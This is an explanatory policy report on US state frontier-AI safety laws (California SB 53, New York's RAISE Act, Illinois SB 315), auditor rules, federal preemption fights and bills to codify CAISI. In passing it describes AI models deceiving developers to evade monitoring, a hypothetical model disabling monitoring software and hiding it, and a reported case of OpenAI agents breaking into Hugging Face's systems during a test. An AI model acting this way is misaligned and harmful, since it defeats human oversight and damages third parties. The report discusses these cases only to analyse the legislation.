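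The leading companies also had less reason to oppose SB 53. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though some did so inconsistently. SB 53 therefore required the more careful companies to continue and the others to catch up. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

California enacted a frontier AI law within a year of the SB 1047 veto, which gave the argument between Leicht and Green-Lowe its first test. Leicht had warned against another fight in the state because the opponents of SB 1047 were now organised, and he was wrong about the result. But the advocates won with a bill that demanded little, which is close to what he had recommended, so Green-Lowe cannot cite the win as proof that binding safety rules could have passed too.

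### The common template

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois adopted both definitions.

All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

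- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it handles risks from using the model inside the company. The last item matters because a developer may run its best model internally for months before selling it. The company must update the framework yearly and publish any materially changed version, with reasons for the change, within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

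SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking rules the developer chose itself. The penalty clause allows the attorney general to sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The law does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm that results when a catastrophic risk occurs. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded.

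### New York's shorter deadline

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The final text was weaker than the version the legislature had passed, and Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the change to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

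The amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of the act with California's wording. The original covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final version uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Negotiators also dropped an audit requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

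New York's sponsors still kept several provisions that California's law lacks. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will administer the act. Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners and share its costs. The office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature. This power is the act's most important addition because the office could require more of developers as models change, much as the Bureau of Industry and Security had planned to do under the 2023 order.

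### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. This duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

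The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audits will work. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

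The auditor judges whether the company followed the act and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. State officials may learn little more than the public, because the act entitles them only to a redacted copy. Even so, the audit gives an outsider a legal right to look at internal records, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does.

SB 315 also had unusually broad support. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and lists 11 Republicans among the sponsors, including the party's leaders in both chambers. Most of them signed on only after the Senate had voted, so they did not create the majority, but they evidently saw no danger in supporting the bill publicly. ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it. The NYU Stern Center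 for Business and Human Rights noted that other technology companies lobbied fiercely against it.

### Who will do the auditing?

California took up audits again on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors. SB 813, by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, requires the Government Operations Agency to write rules by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise in assessing AI risks and their independence from the companies they assess, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported.

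Neither bill requires frontier companies to be audited. SB 813 expressly lets developers avoid the designated organisations altogether, but it gives them an incentive to take part. A court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may treat an audit that followed the identified standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to set minimum standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

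The bills respond to a real gap in AI auditing. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected to the Illinois audits, saying that no agreed method or recognised class of auditors exists yet. If California finishes its criteria on time, they will be ready the day the Illinois audits begin, and companies may well choose auditors who meet both states' standards.

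Auditors' independence will be harder to secure than their expertise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models when it investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI supplied the access free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. An auditor that had to pay for such access would need a large fee from the company it was auditing, and one given free access would depend on the company's goodwill.

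### The duties side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | SB 813: rules for verification bodies due by 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Auditors and verification bodies |
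| What developers publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit findings | Nothing |
| Other reports to the state | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | Same | Same | None from developers |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York | No rule for developers |
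| Whistleblowers | Bans retaliation against safety staff; requires an anonymous internal channel | No provision | Similar to California | No rule for developers |
| Audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Standards for auditors; developers need not hire one |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of costs | Every year, with a share of costs | Registry of auditors |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | SB 813: loss of designation |
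| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Financial Services office for registration | Attorney general; emergency management agency for registration | Government Operations Agency |

### One developer in three states

A hypothetical company earned $600 million last year, has just used exactly 10^26 operations to train a model, and plans to release it in all three states in March 2028. The laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they also count later fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. The model would therefore exceed the threshold before its release. The company's revenue makes it a large developer.

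In California, a large frontier developer must post a framework on its website and publish a report when it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must tell employees who work on safety that they have a right to report dangers, and give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. If one of these employees sues for retaliation and shows that reporting a danger contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

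The same framework and report should mostly satisfy New York's RAISE Act, although the Act requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The company must also pay its share of the office's costs and register before it can operate the model there. If it is privately held, it must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it.

Illinois requires the company to file another registration, renew it every year, and pay another share of costs. The risk summaries must also be machine-readable. The company must hire an auditor and later publish the auditor's findings.

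Suppose engineers discover that the model has been disabling the company's monitoring software and hiding the fact, in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. The company has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois. California allows 15 days, but there is little point in waiting. If the model's behaviour puts lives in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

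If the company told nobody, a first violation could cost it up to $1 million in each state, or half of one per cent of its revenue. A second could cost up to $7 million in total, a little over one per cent. These sums are small for a company of this size, and the bad publicity would probably hurt it more.

If the company had earned $400 million instead, it would still have to publish a basic report on the model and disclose incidents. But all three laws impose civil penalties only on large developers, so the company would face no fine under them for ignoring those duties. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no sales could be in the same position.

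### Enforcement so far

Only SB 53 was in force by September 2026, and the public can see very little of how it is working. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework or a report on a new model, but incident reports, summaries on internal use and whistleblower reports go to the state in confidence and are exempt from California's public-records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

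Outsiders therefore cannot count the filings or tell whether companies are reporting what they should, so they do not know whether California's law, SB 53, is producing the information legislators wanted. Someone who believes that a company has breached its framework can complain to the attorney general, but only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. The attack suggests that SB 53's definition of an incident may be too narrow. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage is reportable under the law only if the agents deceived their developer as described in the fourth category, and lawyers could dispute whether they did. The RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it would have covered the case more easily. In the New York State Senate's original text,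 a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hochul's amendment replaced that definition with California's.

### Objections to the state laws

Some people who wanted the laws also complain that they require too little of companies. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state senate, introduced a bill that would let New York's new office set minimum standards for company frameworks, so that the frameworks prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (Legilist's *S 10456* (2026)). The bill was still in committee. According to ChatAI, Anthropic argued for SB 315 on the grounds that the law formalised measures leading developers already took.

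A voluntary practice is worth more once a company can be fined for abandoning it without notice. But the laws still let a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification, so they are better at preventing companies from lying about their safety measures than at preventing them from lowering their standards. The strongest case for the laws is probably that they create offices, reporting channels and legal definitions that a later legislature can build on, as Illinois built on California's.

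In practice, California makes rules for the whole country, because a developer has one website and usually one version of each model. Others object that one state should not do this. DLA Piper (2026) described the state laws as an emerging "de facto national standard". Newsom wrote in his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, of shaping policy "beyond our borders" while no comprehensive federal framework existed. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation.

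The states acted because there was no federal law, but that does not show that voters in Texas should accept a decision made in Sacramento. The decision is easier to accept because it was modest. SB 53 does not stop a company from selling any model anywhere, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reports, and New York copied this arrangement.

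The three states' laws on frontier models share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called "the same core regulatory template". No company has to break one of these laws to obey another, and it can comply with all three by meeting the shortest deadline and the strictest disclosure rule. The industry's most familiar objection is still that 50 states will produce 50 conflicting sets of rules. Levi and colleagues warned of an "emerging patchwork", and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counted more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. But most bills never pass, and the total includes bills on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software.

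Companies have to duplicate some compliance work, which is annoying but affordable for those with at least $500 million in revenue. Differences between the state laws could become a more serious problem. New York's office may add requirements that the other states lack, and a federal rule that satisfied California and New York would not satisfy Illinois unless it also required independent audits. Lawmakers in California and Illinois evidently see some merit in the complaint about a patchwork of laws, since both states bar their own cities from regulating catastrophic risks from frontier developers.

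### What the states added to the 2023 order, and what they cannot do

Under Biden's order, which used the same compute threshold, companies reported only to the Commerce Department. The state laws give frontier developers duties that the order did not. Developers must publish their safety plans, follow them and avoid misleading the public about them. The laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents, protect employees and, in Illinois, require an outside check.

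The order was stronger in other respects. It required companies to report training they were still planning, whereas the states' model reports are due only on release. It covered large computing clusters, and its lower threshold for biological models would have covered many that the state laws will not. It had no revenue test, so a start-up with a huge model and no sales would have had to report the same information as OpenAI. Companies also had to hand over the results of their dangerous-capability tests, while the states mostly require only summaries.

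Some of the missing work needs a federal body. A state emergency office has no access to classified information about nuclear weapons, so it cannot properly test whether a model would help someone build one. It cannot control exports either. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the federal government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. No state has comparable power. State laws also do not cover the federal government's own use of AI. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

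State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but no federal agency has to read or act on them. Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government" when he signed the September bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). The states still need a federal partner for testing that depends on secret information, and no statute guarantees that they will have one.

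## Federal attempts to override state laws, December 2025 to December 2026

Congress twice refused to override state AI laws in 2025, so Trump tried to weaken them without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge these laws. A year later the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois were still law. But federal pressure had helped stop a similar bill in Utah, and Colorado had replaced a different kind of AI law while the Justice Department was suing over it.

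### What Trump told the agencies to do

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The main grounds for a challenge are that a law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The Commerce Secretary had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should examine. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information.

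The disclosure clause matters most to safety advocates, because SB 53 and the laws modelled on it work mainly by making companies publish information. A company could argue that a duty to publish a safety framework is compelled speech. However, Trump singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and Latham & Watkins noted that the final order does not mention California's AI laws.

States on the list would also lose some federal money. Trump used the broadband programme as leverage, as Cruz had in June 2025, but targeted only the funding that states do not need for building networks. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) makes states with onerous laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Trump also told other agencies to review their discretionary grants.

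The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, to explain when its founding statute displaces state AI laws. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) reported that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), also independent, was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard would threaten the frontier laws more directly than anything else in the order. But the FCC regulates telephones, broadcasting and broadband, and no statute clearly gives it power over AI developers.

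### Why the president needs a court, a state or Congress

Under the Constitution, federal statutes override state law, as do agency regulations that a statute authorises, but a president's instruction to his own agencies does not. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, made this argument four days after the signing. He wrote that the president has no authority "to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

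Trump therefore depended on other people's decisions. A judge could strike down a state law, a state could give up its law to keep a grant, or an agency could persuade a court that an older federal statute already overrides the state law. All three routes have legal weaknesses.

The commerce argument rests on a rule that states may not discriminate against trade from other states or burden it excessively. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco. In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The funding threat is legally doubtful because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and the broadband statute does not mention AI laws. Cruz had asked Congress to write such a condition into law, and the Senate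 refused. Agency statements explain how an agency reads a statute, but judges can read it differently.

### A letter to Utah

The administration had its clearest success in a state legislature in Utah, where it used none of these legal tools. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, had introduced HB 286, a bill close to California's SB 53. It used the same compute threshold, and its strictest rules applied only to companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to reach minors would also have needed a child-protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

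On 12 February 2026 the White House office that deals with state governments wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and viewed it as "an unfixable bill". The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith (2026) writes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew it.

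The letter had no legal force, and it may not have been the only reason the bill failed. But Republican senators in Utah had little to gain from passing a bill that a Republican White House had rejected outright, and because the letter called it "unfixable", they had little reason to try amending it. Green-Lowe had advised advocates to find Republicans willing to support their bills on the record. Fiefia did more than that, but the bill still failed. The same letter would presumably have had much less effect on Democrats in Sacramento or Albany.

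In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so defying the White House on AI evidently did not ruin him politically. The result is weak evidence that Republican voters liked HB 286, because many things affect a primary.

### Colorado changes its own law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and had little to do with catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

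The suits were probably only part of the reason, since a state confident in its law might have waited for the judge to rule. Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the original act, and legislators had already postponed its start in 2025, before Trump's order.

Still, the episode shows that state laws are less secure than advocates had hoped. A state can repeal its own law by an ordinary vote, and a president can make it expensive and uncertain for the state to keep it. This pressure works best on a law that already has opponents within the state. SB 53 is in a better position because the leading developers were already mostly doing what it requires before it passed.

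### A theory without a ruling

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the commission's theory, a law like Colorado's 2024 act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means a federal statute displaces a state law without mentioning it, usually because nobody could obey both or because the state law defeats the federal one's purpose. Here the state law would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices, because a company forced to change a model's truthful answers would be deceiving its customers.

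EPIC replied in its comments that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The example was also out of date, because Colorado had replaced the act nearly seven weeks earlier. Even if judges accepted the theory, it would hardly affect the frontier laws, which require companies to write plans and report incidents but do not specify how a model must answer.

By 29 November 2026, no court had ruled against a state AI law as a result of the task force's work or the commission's theory, though Broadband Breakfast still listed such a ruling as something to watch for. This offers only limited reassurance about the frontier laws, because no judge has upheld them against these arguments either.

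### Three years without state rules

Congress could settle by statute whether federal law overrides state AI laws. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework for such a statute, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a detailed draft bill with two more House members from each party. Unlike the moratorium, it paired preemption with federal rules for frontier developers. Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could have kept laws of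 general application, their ordinary rules on compensation for injury, and laws on what happens once a model is deployed.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could displace all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office preferred the term "federalized", because state attorneys general could have enforced the federal replacements. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. California would also have lost its rule requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

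The ban and the federal duties on transparency and audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have had up to a year to hire their first auditor, so the audits might have run for only about two years.

Safety groups opposed the preemption clause even though the draft contained much of what they wanted. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that turned a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

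On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The worry is reasonable, because development and deployment are hard to separate. If a state required chatbots not to encourage self-harm, a company could argue that it can comply only by training the model differently, and that the state is therefore regulating development.

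### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Its preemption clause, section 9(b), bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause.

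The clause is less clear than the summary. The bill does not define "new", so California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. A court would have to weigh that argument against the word "enforce", which suggests that the sponsors meant the clause to cover existing laws too.

In return, the federal rules would be stronger than the states' in several ways. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and violations could cost $1 million a day. A licensed outside body would also judge whether the very largest developers' precautions are good enough. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state has.

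The exchange in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has gaps, though. Section 9 has no starting date, so it would apply at once, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. In the meantime, companies might not have to publish a framework under either state or federal law. Section 9 also protects every company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties begin only above 10^26 operations. A state could not require the developer of a small biological model to report dangerous test results, even though the bill would not require it either. Biden's order had covered such models from 10^23 operations. Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

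The FRONTIER Act also leaves out the June draft's nationwide protection for AI whistleblowers, which the online essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called the draft's best-thought-out provision. The Act does create a confidential channel through which anyone could report an incident. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas in section 9.

### Trahan's floor

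On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaces section 9(b) with floor preemption, under which federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Politico reported that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month.

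A hypothetical state audit law shows how the two versions differ. Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and a state then passes a stricter law on frontier audits. The state law applies to a company with $900 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over the last three years. This company is a large developer under the federal bill because it exceeds $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It is well short of the $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending that define a very large developer, so its only federal audit duty is a yearly check on whether it follows its own framework.

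| What the state law requires | Under section 9(b) | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| An audit every six months | Barred, because auditing is a covered area | Stands, because the federal audit is yearly |
| The auditor must judge whether the framework is good enough | Barred | Stands, because federal law requires this only of very large developers |
| The attorney general receives the audit report without redactions | Barred | Stands, because the federal report may be redacted |
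| The company may not punish employees who talk to the auditor | Probably stands, as it is outside the three areas | Stands |
| State agencies may buy only from audited developers | Stands, under the exception for state purchasing | Stands |
| The auditor may own a small stake in the company | Falls with the rest of the audit duty | Gives way to the federal ban on financial interests |

Under section 9(b), the state would lose nearly all of its audit law. A large state could recover some of the law's effect by refusing to buy AI from companies that had not passed the stricter audit, but a developer that sells little to state governments could ignore this.

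The state law in the last row is hard to judge against a federal floor because it is stricter than the federal rules in most respects and looser in one. If courts compare the laws duty by duty, they would throw out only the clause on auditors' stakes. If they ask whether the state law as a whole is "more protective", a company could argue that they should throw out all of it. Trahan's final text will need to specify which comparison applies and who makes it.

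### The industry's case for one rule

A federal floor gives companies less than they want, since they would still have to meet the strictest state's standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says the aim is a single approach that companies can follow everywhere. At a conference in Washington on 1 December, he gave the example of online-safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He also warned that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

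In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including around $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If state laws barely affect adoption, most of the $600 billion would not materialize.

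The figure also covers state AI laws of every kind. Wagener counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a handful of these are frontier laws, so they can account for little of the cost. Schruers's best examples came from other fields, and a small business that only uses AI has no obligations under SB 53. His argument is much stronger against differing state rules on chatbots or hiring than against the laws that section 9(b) would displace.

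There is a better argument for federal rules on frontier models, and opponents of broad preemption accept part of it. At the same conference, Fiefia said that states should keep their authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler thought Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. A federal law could then leave courts to resolve direct conflicts with state law in the ordinary way. Fiefia's division would trouble safety advocates if the federal rules were weak, because their state laws address the catastrophic risks it would hand to the federal government.

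### Prospects in December 2026

H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress in early January, and Trahan will have to introduce her version again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill setting minimum federal standards because it allowed stricter state laws, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

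Keith reported that Schruers, one of the speakers in Washington, thought Congress would do something but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Fiefia and Butler, who also spoke, did not expect a comprehensive law within a year. Fiefia, who will move to the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

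## Writing the federal testing institute into law, 2024 to 2026

The proposal to write the federal testing institute into law had fewer opponents than anything else safety advocates wanted from Congress. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had backed the institute alongside advocates. A House committee approved a bill for it 29 to 0 in June 2026, but Congress had not passed one by the start of December 2026.

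### From the 2024 bills to the 2026 bills

Two committees approved bills in 2024 to write what was then the AI Safety Institute into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved Maria Cantwell and Todd Young's Future of AI Innovation Act in July, at the meeting where Ted Cruz tried to add a repeal of the 2023 order. The House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in September. Companies and advocacy groups wrote to Congress asking it to pass such a law before a new president took office. Neither chamber voted on its bill, and both bills expired on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Trump revoked the 2023 order.

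Young and Cantwell reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026 with Democrat John Hickenlooper and Republican Marsha Blackburn, whose reversal had defeated the moratorium on state AI laws. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) says the new version reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute as CAISI. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, now chaired by Cruz, who had criticized the 2024 version.

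In the House, the statute began as part of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would also have blocked state laws on developing AI models. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 to 2029. It would also have moved CAISI out of NIST, its parent agency, and put it in charge of licensing the private bodies that audit frontier developers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

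*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the whole draft would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. On 18 June Obernolte introduced the CAISI part as the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, with three other Republicans and the Democrat Valerie Foushee. The bill had no preemption clause, and it gave CAISI only $20 million a year and no role in licensing auditors.

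The House Science Committee approved it a week later with no votes against. The committee also approved, by the same margin, a bill to write the National AI Research Resource into law.

### What each bill would create

The committee worked from a revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It differs in substance from the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

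| | House: H.R. 9363 | Senate: S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Measure AI risks to national and economic security, and test American and foreign models | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
| Who runs it | A director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | No separate head; the director of NIST is responsible |
| Special hiring | Up to 15 experts, at up to the vice-president's salary | Raises the limit for all of NIST from 15 experts to 30, until the end of 2035 |
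| Money | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | No sum in the section that creates the center |
| Testing of companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to regulate | None | No new enforcement power |
| End date | Five years after enactment | None for the center; seven years for a testing programme run with the Energy Department |
| Progress | Committee approval in June 2026; no floor vote by mid-September | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026 |

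The Senate bill describes something closer to a standards office. Its 17 functions include producing guidelines for labelling AI-generated content and a list of occupations that need training in AI. Model testing appears mainly in the separate programme with the Energy Department. That programme would let companies submit models voluntarily and could use classified facilities to test them for offensive cyber capabilities and the ability to help with weapons.

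H.R. 9363 would make testing the institute's main job. The director would make voluntary agreements with developers, run classified or unclassified evaluations, and compare American models with those of rival countries. The bill would also rename the institute again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but keep its initials.

The House bill would also partly address a worry that safety advocates had about Lutnick's 2025 instructions, which emphasized "demonstrable" risks. It would require the Commerce Secretary to report to Congress every year on security-relevant capabilities that the director expects AI systems to "plausibly possess" in coming years. The committee then added three amendments, covering standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. These subjects are closer than anything on Lutnick's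 list to evasion of human control, which Biden had asked about in his 2023 order.

Other late changes had the opposite effect. The earlier version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to publish the center's standards and guidelines. The revised text drops that duty, although the committee described it as making "conforming and technical changes". It also replaces "covered frontier system" with "covered artificial intelligence system", which officials would define by its implications for national or economic security. They would do so in coordination with the White House science office and the Director of National Intelligence. A later director could use that wording to include small but dangerous biological models, or to focus on whatever the administration regarded as an economic threat.

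### A budget a sixth the size of Britain's

Congress funds agencies in two steps. It first passes an authorising law, which sets up a programme and states how much may be spent on it. It then provides the actual money in a yearly appropriation, which can be much less. Congress can also appropriate money for something it never authorised. It gave the institute $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

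Even that money was not guaranteed. In the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

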